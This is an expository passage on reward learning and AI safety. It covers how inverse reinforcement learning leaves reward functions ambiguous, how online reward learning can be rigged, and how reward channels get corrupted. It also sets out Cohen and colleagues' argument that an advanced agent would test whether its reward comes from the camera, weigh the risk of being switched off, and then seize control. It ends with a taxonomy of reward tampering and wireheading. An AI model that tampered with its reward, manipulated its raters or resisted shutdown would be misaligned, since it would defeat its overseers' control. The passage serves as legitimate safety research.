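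Skalse and colleagues call this kind of change redistribution. Suppose a learner's data cannot rule it out, and the learner moves to an environment where some actions have different outcome probabilities. They prove that for any choice of average rewards for those actions in the new environment, some reward function produces them and still fits all the old data. The proof requires rewards that depend on an action's outcome. It does not apply to rewards that depend only on the state and the action, though such rewards already have the old probabilities built into them.

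The table gives the results for six kinds of data. "Harmless" means that every reward function that fits the data leads to a policy that is optimal under the true reward function. A changed environment has different transitions but the same discount factor.

| Data | What stays open | Same environment | Changed environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best behaviour in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions best | Harmless | No guarantee |
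| Noisy behaviour, with better actions more frequent | Shaping and redistribution | Harmless | No guarantee |
| Exact return of each complete trajectory | Shaping with potential 0 at the start; rewards for moves out of reach | Harmless | Matters if new moves come within reach |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Shaping with equal potential at every start; rewards for moves out of reach | Harmless | Matters if new moves come within reach |
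| Noisy comparisons of fragments of trajectories | Rewards for impossible moves | Harmless | Matters if those moves become possible |
| Error-free comparisons of fragments | Scale and impossible moves; in some environments much more | Can matter | Can matter |

Oddly, people who make mistakes supply more information than people who never do. The standard model says that people confuse two trajectories more often the closer their returns are:

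$$P(\text{prefer 2 to 1}) = \frac{e^{\beta G_2}}{e^{\beta G_1} + e^{\beta G_2}}$$

If people make fewer mistakes when comparing outcomes that differ more in value, their rate of mistakes reveals how large the difference is. Error-free comparisons lack this information. Someone who always prefers three diamonds to one, and one to none, might score these outcomes 3, 1 and 0, or 1.5, 1 and 0. An even chance of three diamonds or none is better than one diamond for certain under the first set of scores, but worse under the second. A program that learns from error-free comparisons of these outcomes cannot tell which set is right, so it may choose the wrong policy even in the environment it learned from.

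This advantage depends on people making mistakes exactly as the formula assumes, which Skalse and colleagues think is unlikely. Reward models for chat assistants use a version of the same formula. Since people only compare responses to the same prompt, a reward model would fit the data equally well if it scored every response to one prompt ten points higher. This does no harm to a system that only has to choose among responses to a given prompt.

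### Several environments narrow the set

For demonstrators who act noisily, the set of reward functions that fit has an exact description. Cao and colleagues consider an agent that maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random, with $\lambda$ setting the size of the bonus. If its policy is $\pi$, the reward functions that fit are all those of the form

$$f(s,a) = \lambda \ln \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

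where $T$ gives the probability of each next state and $v$ is any function of the state whatever. Each choice of $v$ says how good the agent's future looks from each state. With 10 states and 4 actions there are 40 rewards to find. The policy supplies only 30 independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1, and the other 10 are the values of $v$.

Behaviour under one set of conditions reflects both the immediate reward of an action and the value of where it leads, and a second set of conditions can separate the two. Suppose the robot in the corridor is less patient, with a discount factor of 0.5. Under $R$ it still goes to the Dock. Under $R'$, starting from West, it would earn 4.5 by going to the Dock and about 5.33 by shuttling between West and Middle for ever, so it never reaches the Dock. The two reward functions were indistinguishable at 0.9 but produce different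 behaviour at 0.5.

Cao and colleagues prove that two demonstrators with the same reward function are enough to determine it up to an added constant, provided that their discount factors or environments differ sufficiently. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains this condition in terms of reward shaping: identification fails if shaping in one environment and a different shaping in the other can produce the same reward function.

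But the theorem assumes that the designers know both policies, both discount factors and the amount of randomness. If the two sets of conditions differ only slightly, a small error in estimating the policies can cause a large error in the inferred reward. It may also be hard to find two people who want the same things and differ only in patience.

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pursue the more modest aim of keeping an agent's mistakes low without first identifying the reward function. The agent does a series of tasks for a person, who demonstrates the right behaviour whenever the agent does something worse than the person would have done.

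### Rewards recovered from language models

Researchers have begun to apply the same methods to language models. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, review alignment work as a form of inverse reinforcement learning, since developers have to build the reward from human data. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) makes the connection exact for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy example responses. It treats the text so far as the state and the next token (a word or part of one) as the action, with no discounting, and shows that this training is equivalent to a known method of inverse reinforcement learning. The log-probability of each token then splits into a reward and a shaping term:

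$$\ln \pi(a \mid s) = r(s,a) + v(s') - v(s)$$

This is Cao and colleagues' formula with $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ equal to 1. If $v$ is 0 at the end of a response, the token rewards add up to the log-probability of the whole response plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The model's probabilities therefore determine how the recovered reward ranks complete responses to a prompt, but not how that reward is divided among the tokens.

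Ranking responses by their probability under the model is close to using a reward function that rewards whatever the demonstrator did. *IR$^3$* (2026) tries to learn more by using inverse reinforcement learning to reconstruct the objective implicit in a model trained on human feedback. It represents this objective as a separate network, then searches that network for features connected with reward hacking. This could be useful for auditing a model, but the reconstruction summarises the model's behaviour on the assumption that the model is close to optimal at maximising something. Without that assumption, the same behaviour fits very different goals.

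### Telling goals from errors

People often fail to act in the way that would best get them what they want, and their errors are not just random. For example, a man might set his alarm for six every evening, then switch it off every morning and sleep until seven. He may want to get up at six but lack the willpower, or he may want to sleep until seven and have a pointless habit of setting alarms. A machine designed to help him would wake him at six in the first case and let him sleep in the second.

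In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person by a pair $(p, R)$. The reward function $R$ represents what the person wants, and the planner $p$, which includes the person's biases and mistakes, turns any reward function into a policy. A pair fits the observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. Without restrictions on the planner, every reward function is part of a pair that fits, because some planner turns it into $\pi$.

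Three of the pairs that always fit are plainly absurd:

- The man wants nothing, and his planner produces his actual behaviour whatever he wants.
- He wants, at each moment, exactly the action he takes, and he is perfectly rational.
- He wants to avoid exactly the actions he takes, and he always picks the worst action available.

Observing a person in more environments doesn't help identify their reward function, because a suitable planner (a model of how the person turns rewards into actions) can account for any behaviour in any number of environments. For any policy a machine adopts on the person's behalf, some reward function that fits their behaviour makes the policy's loss at least half the worst possible loss.

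When many theories fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair of planner and reward function by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and argue that this preference favours the wrong pairs. The shortest program for any pair that fits the behaviour needs only a few more lines to apply the planner to the reward function, which gives the policy, and a few more to turn the policy into any of the absurd pairs. The programs for the absurd pairs are therefore never much longer than the shortest one. A sensible pair also has a rival with an almost equally short program, in which the reward function has the opposite sign and the planner reverses it back.

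They also argue that a sensible pair must be longer than these, because it has to specify how mistaken each choice is. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what people would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair would have to specify the size of that error for every product and person. Cultures disagree about what counts as rational, and people change their minds about it.

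This part of the argument is weaker because something like goals and habits of thought presumably produces human behaviour. The shortest program for that behaviour might therefore contain them, however long it is. Even so, simplicity would hardly separate a sensible pair of goals and habits from its reversed version. The two differ in length by a few characters, and which is shorter may depend on the programming language.

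Armstrong and Mindermann write that their result is "no reason for despair". People often agree when they judge each other's wishes and mistakes, so they must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simple explanations. If designers could give a machine a few of these assumptions, such as that people are at least weakly rational, it might infer the others. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) suggests a possible source of such assumptions in psychologists' models of how people infer one another's goals, which could serve as a benchmark for learned reward functions.

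*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) is about how many assumptions a machine would need to learn what people prefer. In the optimistic scenario, people label a few examples of biases and preferences, which gives the machine a rough enough idea of a preference to learn from psychology papers, encyclopedias and novels. In the pessimistic scenario, biases and preferences are too entangled for this to work. Armstrong considers one bias, the effect of irrelevant numbers on prices, to be formally very close to a taste and quite unlike other biases such as hindsight bias. A machine without the right categories would treat a psychology paper as just another piece of human behaviour.

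In a comment on the post, Sammy Martin proposed using what people say they approve of as a second source of evidence. People often do things that differ from what they approve of, and they tend to discount the future more in their actions than in their stated wishes. Where actions and wishes differ, there is probably a bias. For example, the man with the alarm clock may well say he wishes someone would get him out of bed.

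Language models have since been trained on much of the literature Armstrong had in mind, and they can easily identify textbook biases. This supports the optimistic scenario for familiar cases. The pessimistic scenario concerns choices that nobody has labelled, including some that people disagree about.

### Rigging the answer

If assumptions made in advance may be wrong, designers might prefer a system that keeps learning its reward function by asking people while it acts. But what people tell it then depends partly on what it does. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the danger with a child who asks a parent which career to aim for and adopts whatever answer the parent gives. Being a banker brings a reward of 10 because it is easier to succeed at, while being a doctor brings a reward of 1.

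Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". By choosing whom to ask, the child chooses the reward function, and a child who maximises reward asks the mother. This remains true if asking her reduces the reward by 1 point whatever the career, since the child then gets 9 points by asking her and 1 by asking the father. But under either reward function alone, asking her is now worse than asking him, so the child accepts a certain loss of reward to get the answer it prefers.

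Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's policy can change the average of the reward functions it might learn, weighted by their probability. A stronger safeguard than preventing rigging is to make the process uninfluenceable, so that the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent's actions can reveal but not change. For example, if a child's parents are certain to give the same answer and the child doesn't know what it is, the child can learn it by asking either parent but can't change it by choosing whom to ask.

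A chess example shows that an agent can gain by manipulating its reward function even when its actions leave the average reward function unchanged. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and it gets a reward of 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, it may swap the rewards so that it gets 1 if the other side wins. Whether or not it swaps, it has a one-half chance of being rewarded for a white win and a one-half chance of being rewarded for a black win, so the process is unriggable. The agent swaps anyway, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

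The same team trained agents on a grid version of the career problem, where each step subtracts 0.1 from the reward. In one run, both parents would have said "doctor", but the standard agent learned never to ask. Without an answer, it treated the two careers as equally likely to be right, so it chose banking. It scored that choice at 4.9 points, but the reward function its parents would have given it scored the choice at −0.1.

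Their remedy is to define the reward function by what people would have said if the agent had followed some fixed default policy. An agent told to maximise the reward that someone will write in an envelope in an hour's time can write it itself. If it is told instead to maximise the reward that someone *would* have written had nobody switched it on, writing in the envelope doesn't help it. In the grid world, an agent built this way went straight to the doctor's stethoscope and earned a reward of 0.9. Assistance games also aim to make the goal independent of the machine's actions, by treating the person's goal as a fixed fact that the machine doesn't know.

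Armstrong and colleagues expect that almost any process people can modify while it runs will be riggable. To avoid this, designers must decide a great deal beforehand, including what counts as asking and who counts as a parent.

### What learned reward models track

Developers can prevent this kind of rigging by training a reward model first and keeping it fixed while the language model learns from it. The reward then depends on what the reward model learned from the comparisons. If the better response in every pair is also the longer one, a reward for quality and a reward for length fit the comparisons equally well.

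Real reward models seem to learn a mixture of correctness and other features. *BiasReducer* (2026) reports that they can favour features such as length, formatting, confidence and agreement with the user over correctness. *SteerRM* (2026) cites RM-Bench, a test in which many reward models do little better than chance in a hard setting that controls for style. These models may predict human preferences well on ordinary pairs of responses, where style and substance go together, but still reward a language model that learns to produce the style alone.

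Some of the ambiguity is in the data people use to check reward models. *UNMASK* (2026) searched RewardBench 2, a benchmark of human preferences, for surface features that predict which response is preferred. In the safety part, apologetic refusals predicted the label without exception. Length and formatting were the strongest predictors in another part, while in a third none of 95 candidate features proved predictive. A reward model could therefore score well on some parts of the benchmark by relying on surface features.

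*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ignavier Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proves that a program can recover the factors behind people's intended preferences even if nobody has measured the spurious ones. The proof assumes a particular account of how both kinds of factor produce the text. Like Cao and colleagues' theorem, the guarantee depends on its assumption.

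A reward model is easier to study than a person in one way, because researchers can use it to score any text they write, as often as they like. *RewardExplainer* (2026) learns from counterfactual feedback, meaning how a reward model's preferences change when answers are altered. It uses the biases it finds to build new training data for the reward model. Length is easy to test this way because anyone can write a short good answer and a long bad one. It is much harder to construct a comparison that separates an outcome from the signal that reports it.

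## Whether a learner can tell what its reward is about

The designers of the diamond robot know that the 1 in its memory stands for a diamond on the floor. If the robot infers anything about its reward, it must do so from a history in which every delivery came with a camera report and every camera report came with a 1. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently capable agent would notice that such a history leaves unclear what is being rewarded, run an experiment to find out, and end up pursuing the signal. They state the assumptions behind this conclusion, so a critic can say which one to reject.

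### The box and the camera

The argument starts by assuming that the designers have a magic box, which they could never have in reality. The box displays a number between 0 and 1 that represents how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be. With such a box, nobody has to write down a goal or learn it from people. Michael Cohen, the lead author, describes this set-up in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

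To get the number to the agent, the designers point a camera at the box. A program reads the digits in the image and sends the result to the agent as its reward. Nobody can write a program that models the whole world, so the agent has to learn how its actions affect the number.

After a while, at least two hypotheses about the reward fit everything the agent has observed. The distal hypothesis is that the reward equals the number the box displays, and the proximal hypothesis is that it equals the number the camera captures. Cohen took the names from the problem of distal content in philosophy, which is the problem of explaining why a perception is about a distant object rather than, say, the light that reaches the eye. The agent could also consider the number sent down the wire from the camera, but two hypotheses are enough for the argument.

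Bayes' rule gives the odds between them after the agent has observed data $D$:

$$\frac{P(\text{proximal} \mid D)}{P(\text{distal} \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid \text{proximal})}{P(D \mid \text{distal})} \times \frac{P(\text{proximal})}{P(\text{distal})}$$

As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, both hypotheses predict the same reward at every step. The first fraction on the right is then 1, so the odds don't change. An agent that starts by giving the proximal hypothesis a 1% chance, or odds of 1 to 99, still gives it those odds after a million such steps.

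Suppose the box displays 0.4, and the agent holds a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the lens. The distal hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.4, and the proximal hypothesis predicts 1. The agent receives 1 because the program reads the number in the image. The agent therefore rejects the distal hypothesis, which gave this result zero probability.

Cohen and colleagues point out that an agent may conclude that people were satisfied by the sending of the reward itself, and that "no observation can refute that". No test could rule this out, because the number the agent receives is always the number that someone or something sent.

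Accidents can have the same effect as experiments. Suppose glare makes the program misread a digit, and the agent can tell from another view what the box displayed. If such errors occur at one step in a thousand under the distal hypothesis, a single misreading multiplies the odds for the proximal hypothesis by about a thousand, from 1:99 to roughly 10:1.

### When a test is worth its cost

A planner that maximises expected reward runs the test only if it expects to gain by it. Suppose the box has been displaying 0.95 and the agent expects to act for another 1,000 steps. If the proximal hypothesis is true, the agent could hold up a 1 for the rest of that time and gain 0.05 per step, or 50 in total. Suppose it gives this hypothesis a 1% chance, and the test costs 0.3 because the agent does nothing useful while it looks for paper. The expected gain exceeds the cost:

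$$0.01 \times 50 = 0.5 > 0.3$$

So the agent runs the test. It would do so for any probability above 0.6%.

Whether the test is worthwhile depends heavily on the agent's horizon. An agent that cares only about its next five rewards could gain at most 0.25, and a 1% chance of that gain has an expected value of 0.0025. With these numbers, the test raises the agent's expected total reward only if more than 600 steps remain.

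The agent also has more reason to experiment when its intended task is going badly. If the box has been displaying 0.4, holding up a 1 could gain the agent 0.6 per step, or 600 in total, so a 1% chance of that gain has an expected value of 6.

But people may switch the agent off when they see it waving paper at the camera. With the box at 0.95, the agent has 950 points of future reward to lose, so even a one-in-a-thousand risk of being switched off adds 0.95 points to the expected loss from the test, which is enough to make it not worth running.

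### The assumptions behind interference

Cohen restates the assumptions in an essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, and says when he thinks each might fail. Slightly shortened, they are:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent generates hypotheses about its unknown environment at least as well as a human does.
2. An advanced agent that plans under uncertainty probably understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on that understanding.
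3. An advanced agent probably has no large inductive bias against the proximal hypothesis and in favour of the distal one. (An inductive bias is a tendency to favour some hypotheses before seeing any data.)
4. Experiments that distinguish the two hypotheses are possible, and cost little according to both.
5. If no conceivable theoretical argument rules out an achievement, it is probably possible for an agent with a rich enough set of actions.
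6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a suboptimal agent in a game, if winning is possible.

Assumptions 1 to 4 lead to the conclusion that the agent would interfere with its reward. Assumptions 5 and 6 are needed only for the further conclusion that the interference would be catastrophic.

Cohen supports the assumption about generating hypotheses with the example of an agent that talks to a depressed patient. The agent could hardly outperform a human therapist unless it was at least as good as the therapist at thinking of possible causes of the depression. The assumption is plausible for a planning agent with a learned model of its surroundings. A policy trained by policy gradients need not contain any hypothesis about reward, although Cohen argues that no agent could be very good at getting reward in many settings without trying to get it.

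The assumption of rational learning can fail, because Cohen has designed an agent that violates it by planning pessimistically. He doubts that developers would arrive at such a design by accident. He thinks they are more likely to avoid the assumption by penalising a model for drifting away from one that imitates human text, as they already do with language models. An agent that stays close to human behaviour will rarely try things that people rarely try. Cohen expects this penalty to become much less useful once reinforcement learning outperforms people generally. In his essay, he gives a 40% chance that the assumption fails for at least 40% of the most advanced agents run by people who take no precautions in response to the argument. He describes all his estimates as deliberately optimistic.

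Most of the argument depends on the learner having no strong bias, and Cohen grants that this assumption fails for a chess program. "Reward comes from winning on this board" is a far simpler hypothesis than one that describes Earth, a computer that simulates chess and a memory cell that records the result. Testing the second hypothesis would never be worthwhile for the program.

A small difference in description length can bias a learner enough that the test is not worth running. One standard way to assign prior probabilities halves the odds of a hypothesis for every extra bit needed to describe it. In the example with a gain of 50 and a loss of 0.3, the test is worth running only if the proximal hypothesis is at most seven bits longer than the distal one, which is less than the length of one typed character. Making the gain a thousand times as large allows only another ten bits.

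Seventeen bits would not be enough for a chess program to describe the computer that simulates its board. But an agent that works in a warehouse already has to model cameras and computers, so it can state the proximal hypothesis by referring to a different part of the same model. The two hypotheses may then differ in length by only a few bits, and either could be shorter. Cohen expects many advanced agents to start from pretrained models of the world, which would let them state the proximal hypothesis in few additional bits.

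He also argues that an agent that dismissed the proximal hypothesis without evidence would be dogmatic and therefore less competent in general. This argument assumes that the agent treats its goal as one more fact to learn from observation. The agent could instead have a fixed goal, such as diamonds in the goal area, and be open-minded about everything else, including the source of its reward.

In an interview with Hear This Idea, Cohen answers that these are two descriptions of the same agent. An agent that simply wants to win at chess behaves like one that is certain that reward comes from winning, and either way it needs an enormous inductive bias to acquire that goal or that certainty. That seems right, but it leaves open whether training supplies such a bias. His remarks on dogmatism are about how a competent agent forms beliefs, so they are weak evidence about how training determines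 goals.

Designers might try to create the bias deliberately. One of the interviewers suggested holding paper in front of the camera during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. The designers would need another signal, such as a button, to tell it this. The proximal hypothesis would then become "the number the camera sees, unless someone is pressing the button", which is slightly longer and fits just as well. Cohen left open whether enough such steps could make the hypothesis too complicated for the agent to consider. They might if a few bits of complexity matter. But the hypothesis that the reward is whatever number the learning algorithm ends up using is short and covers every exception.

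A chess program has almost no way to test what its reward is about. It could perhaps try to signal to the people watching with odd pawn moves. An agent with many possible actions needs only one experiment that requires little sacrifice, and Cohen argues that anyone who denies that such an experiment exists carries the burden of proof. They would have to rule out every such experiment that an agent better than people at designing experiments could find.

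This argument is persuasive about the materials for a test, which may be just a sheet of paper, but less so about the risk of discovery, which depends on who is watching and what they would do. Some agents also could not use the result of a test, because they stop learning before they act in the world. However, Cohen does not expect many developers to give up continual learning without a good reason.

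### From interference to catastrophe

If an agent held paper in front of a camera, its operators would switch it off. According to Cohen, this is why an agent that plans far ahead would do more than hold up paper. It would need to prevent people from ever interfering, and it would have no natural point at which to stop. For example, if building a defence against comets could raise its chance of maximal reward for the next million years from $1 - 10^{-6}$ to $1 - 10^{-7}$, it would build one. Nothing in the aim of maximising reward penalises using energy that people need.

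The argument that this motive leads to disaster depends on two assumptions. The first is that an agent with enough options could take control. Cohen has designed an exception, in which the agent and a human operator stay in a sealed room throughout an episode, and the episode ends if anything threatens the seal. He doubts that many developers would go to that trouble unless the law required it. The second assumption is that a sufficiently advanced agent would outcompete people for resources, which is close to what "sufficiently advanced" means.

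Cohen doubts that the argument shows weaker agents would cause a catastrophe, because people would switch off an agent that behaved badly but couldn't take over. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) similarly observe that most known examples of reward hacking are benign and that designers can usually fix the objective. They argue that catastrophe becomes the usual result only when a very capable system pursues a fixed objective about outcomes.

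Cohen and Hutter concluded in The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* that if anyone deployed an advanced enough reinforcement learning agent, people would probably not survive. In his essay, Cohen puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 39% or more. Of the 61 percentage points he allows for survival, 48 come from people preventing dangerous agents, 3 from nearly everyone being careful, and only 10 from the possibility that every advanced agent run without precautions violates one of the assumptions. These are one person's judgements, and someone who expects training to produce a strong distal bias would divide the points very differently.

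### When the reward may be corrupt

Cohen's agent tries to maximize the number it receives. A different agent might try to maximize the true reward and treat the number only as evidence of it. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) shows that this agent can do badly too.

They add one element to the Markov decision process, a corruption function $C_s$ that turns the true reward in state $s$ into the reward the agent observes there:

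$$\hat R(s) = C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big)$$

Here $\dot R$ is the true reward and $\hat R$ the observed one, both between 0 and 1. In one example from Everitt and colleagues, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and makes it report a reward of 1. The corruption function turns every true reward into 1 in the shower and leaves rewards unchanged in uncorrupted states. They measure failure by regret, which is how much less true reward the agent collects than the best policy for that environment would.

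"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves a no-free-lunch theorem for the case where any true reward function and any corruption function are possible. In that case, every policy has a worst-case regret of at least half the largest worst-case regret any policy could have.

The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror image. Where the true reward in a state is $\dot R(s)$, the mirror world's true reward is $1 - \dot R(s)$, and its corruption function produces the same observations. The agent cannot tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves the same way in both. Over $t$ steps, its true returns in the two worlds add up to $t$.

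Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0 everywhere else. These observations are correct in one world, but in the mirror world the shower is worth 0 and everything else is worth 1. If the robot spends 70 of 100 steps in the shower, it loses 30 points in the first world and 70 in the second. The two losses add up to 100 whatever the robot does, so at least one of them is 50 or more.

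Everitt and colleagues say the theorem is unsurprising, because it allows worlds in which observed and true reward are unconnected. Armstrong and Mindermann's result about people, in which a suitable planner can explain away any behaviour, has much the same form.

A second theorem is more troubling because it holds for an easier problem, in which at most a few states are corrupt, the agent can go anywhere and stay there, and many states have a high true reward. Even then, for some sets of possible worlds, an agent that maximises expected true reward has nearly the worst possible regret. With 100 states that might be corrupt, its long-run regret can be 0.99 per step.

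This happens because the agent learns about each state only while it is in that state. Once it has visited them all, it settles on the one that seems best. In some possible world that produces the same observations, that state is corrupt and has the lowest true reward of all, and the agent has no way to detect this. The theorem describes a worst case, and the same agent may do well in most worlds. Still, the theorem shows that aiming for the true reward is not enough when all the evidence about a state comes from that state.

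### Reports from elsewhere

The difficulty can disappear when the agent also learns about a state's reward from other states, which Everitt and colleagues call decoupled feedback. For example, a robot might hear stories about showers while it is in the kitchen, or a person might carefully evaluate a past situation after the robot has left it.

Suppose a house has three rooms, every reward is 0 or 1, and the robot knows that at most one room corrupts the rewards it observes. Only the kitchen has a true reward of 1, but every reward the robot observes from the shower is 1.

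| Where the robot is | Ordinary reward there | Decoupled reports on kitchen, hall and shower |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Hall | 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Shower | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

From ordinary rewards, the robot cannot tell whether the kitchen or the shower is the corrupt room, or whether both are as good as they seem. It can tell from decoupled reports, which can describe rooms other than the one it is in. The reports it gets in the kitchen and in the hall match for all three rooms, and both sets could be wrong only if both rooms were corrupt.

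If at most $q$ states are corrupt, an agent that receives reports on a state's reward from more than $2q$ states can learn the true reward by majority vote. One report is enough if it comes from a state that the designers have made safe from corruption. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent with such reports on every state learns the whole true reward function in finite expected time, and that its average regret per step then falls to zero.

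The vote works only if corruption depends on where the agent is when it receives a report. If people misjudge the shower the same way wherever the robot asks them, all the reports will agree and be wrong. The limit $q$ also has to hold however capable the agent becomes. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that learns from stories and finds a state in which all the stories are about its greatness. If an agent could arrange this in most states, the corrupted reports would outnumber the uncorrupted ones.

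Two later papers change the assumptions. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) assumes that corruption is "spiky" relative to a measure of distance between states, which gives the agent another way to learn despite it. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) applies decoupling to a person's approval of actions and finds that agents trained this way have no incentive to tamper, even when they can. Its theory assumes that the person knows the environment well enough to approve the right actions.

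Cohen disputes that last assumption in his essay, because people do not know the long-term value of an advanced agent's most inventive plans. An agent trained on their approval would therefore take the action a person would find most promising, and he considers such an agent no more capable than one that imitates a thoughtful person. He also objects to other kinds of richer feedback, such as having people rate what would have happened under actions the agent never took. The raters would have only the actions and the expected observations to go by, so the agent could learn that a world is good to the extent that it would look good to such a rater. This leaves the same two hypotheses as before, with the rater in place of the camera.

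Everitt and colleagues' theorem and Cohen's objection are compatible. Decoupled reports help against a faulty sensor in the shower, but much less against an error that all the reports share. *REALab* (2020), which studies tampering in simulated worlds where feedback has a physical form, reserves the term "secure feedback" for feedback that the agent cannot influence. A person's rating would meet that standard only if the agent could not affect the person.

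### Whether training can point at things in the world

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), draws a broader conclusion in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. Point 18 is that no sensory signal reliably shows whether a system has done what its operators want. If people generate the reward, a system can get a high reward by deceiving them, corrupting them or replacing them with something else that sends the reward. He argues that even a system that had perfectly acquired the goal of high reward would be lethal if it were powerful enough.

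In point 19, Yudkowsky makes the more general claim that there is no known way to use loss functions (the error scores that training minimises), sensory inputs or rewards to point a system at "latent events and objects and properties in the environment". On paper, he argues, present methods can at best align a system with relatively shallow functions of its sense data and reward. For example, nobody knows a function of a webcam's image that picks out only images from worlds that are safe for the people off camera.

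Yudkowsky claims that designers have no method for choosing an external goal, and that the one kind of goal their methods are built to convey would be fatal. He does not predict that every trained system will want reward. He concedes that a trained system's goal could still point to something in the environment by accident, as some human goals came to do, though many others concern people's own inner states. He also holds, in point 16, that training on an exact loss function does not by itself create a system that pursues that function.

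Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who holds that trained systems do not optimise reward, rejects the second half of this claim. He sees reward as a tool for shaping how a system thinks, so he argues that designers do not need a reward that is safe to maximise and should not want a system that mainly values its reward. In reply to point 19, he argues that nobody knows how to make a trained system care reliably about its sense data or its reward either. If the lack of a method is a reason to doubt that a robot will want diamonds, it is equally a reason to doubt that it will want the camera's report.

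Turner grants that nobody knows how to give a superintelligent agent values that people could live with. His reply therefore gives designers no method and does not refute the first half of Yudkowsky's claim. But it does remove the presumption that a system without an external goal will have reward as its goal instead.

Human error may still favour the hypothesis that the reward is about the signal. In point 20, Yudkowsky notes that people who rate a system's outputs make regular, predictable mistakes, so the hypothesis that best predicts their ratings includes the mistakes. Each mistake is therefore evidence for "what raters approve of" over "what is good". How much this matters depends on what the system does with the evidence. A planner that chooses actions by their predicted reward has to follow it. If training has already left a robot wanting diamonds, the robot learns from the same evidence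 how its reward works, but has no reason to want anything else.

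## Wireheading and reward tampering

A robot that plans for reward may find several ways to get a 1 without bringing in another diamond. In the warehouse it could:

- carry the same diamond out of the goal area and back in
- tape a photograph of a diamond to the camera
- edit the program so that it writes a 1 whatever the camera sees
- trick the warehouse manager into making that edit
- write a 1 into the memory itself

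Carrying the diamond in and out is specification gaming, because the robot scores well on the reward as written and leaves the reward process intact. The other four are reward tampering, in which an agent raises its reward by changing the process that computes it, the inputs to that process, or the people who supply feedback. Designers can stop the gaming with a better rule, but this helps less against tampering, because a rule can't penalise the robot once the robot has replaced it.

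### Where tampering begins

People who write a reward function assume that it will match the one they intend as long as certain conditions hold, such as the agent not editing the code or corrupting the feedback used in training. Everitt and colleagues say that an agent tampers with its reward function when it influences the function by making one of these conditions fail. The agent could do this by editing the program or by tricking the manager, which they call feedback tampering.

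An agent that tampers with the inputs feeds false information to the reward function without changing the function itself. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. Some changes in how the world appears to a sensor are normal, such as an object moving across the image when a camera turns. Everitt and colleagues count a change as tampering when the agent alters the relationship between its observations and the facts that matter for the task more than the designers intended.

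Both definitions refer to what the designers intended, so a Markov decision process alone isn't enough to apply them. It has states, actions and rewards, but nothing in it marks one part of the state as the reward function.

The boundary between reward tampering and gaming is also less firm than the definitions suggest. Everitt and colleagues exclude gaming from reward tampering, but later describe input tampering as a kind of gaming in which the agent gives the reward function misleading information. A practical test is whether the reward would have been right if the function had received accurate information. In the photograph example, it would have been. When the robot carries the same diamond in and out, the camera reports each arrival accurately, so the fault is in the rule.

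### One name for several failures

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) called most of these failures "reward hacking", by which they meant any easy solution that formally maximises an objective but perverts its intent. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might close its eyes, which is input tampering, and one rewarded for using cleaning supplies might pour bleach down the drain, which is gaming. They also included agents that interfere with the sensor or circuit that computes the reward, which they said is often called wireheading. They found this especially worrying when a person supplies the reward, because the agent then has a reason to coerce or harm that person.

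Amodei and colleagues wanted a broad term because they suspected the failures had general causes. Later writers used "wireheading" in both broader and narrower senses. The Next Web (2021) applied it to a robot that pours cleaning fluid down the sink, which involves no interference with the reward process. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) reserves it for rewriting the source code of the reward function. In *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, it means tampering with the signal on its way to the learning algorithm, and rewriting the function is a separate category.

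A claim that reinforcement learning leads to wireheading may be about agents that exploit badly written rules or about agents that break into their own reward process. Evidence for one is weak evidence for the other. A game-playing agent can exploit a scoring rule without knowing that a computer keeps the score, but it would need a model of that computer to edit the computer's memory on purpose.

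Wireheading, in the broad sense that fits most of the literature, is when an agent takes control of its own reward signal instead of bringing about what the signal was meant to track. The robot could do this through the camera, the program, the manager or the memory. *Clarifying wireheading terminology* points out that an agent can change the reward function or the signal only if it is part of its own environment, whereas gaming can happen in a sealed simulation.

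### From a chess robot to the reward process

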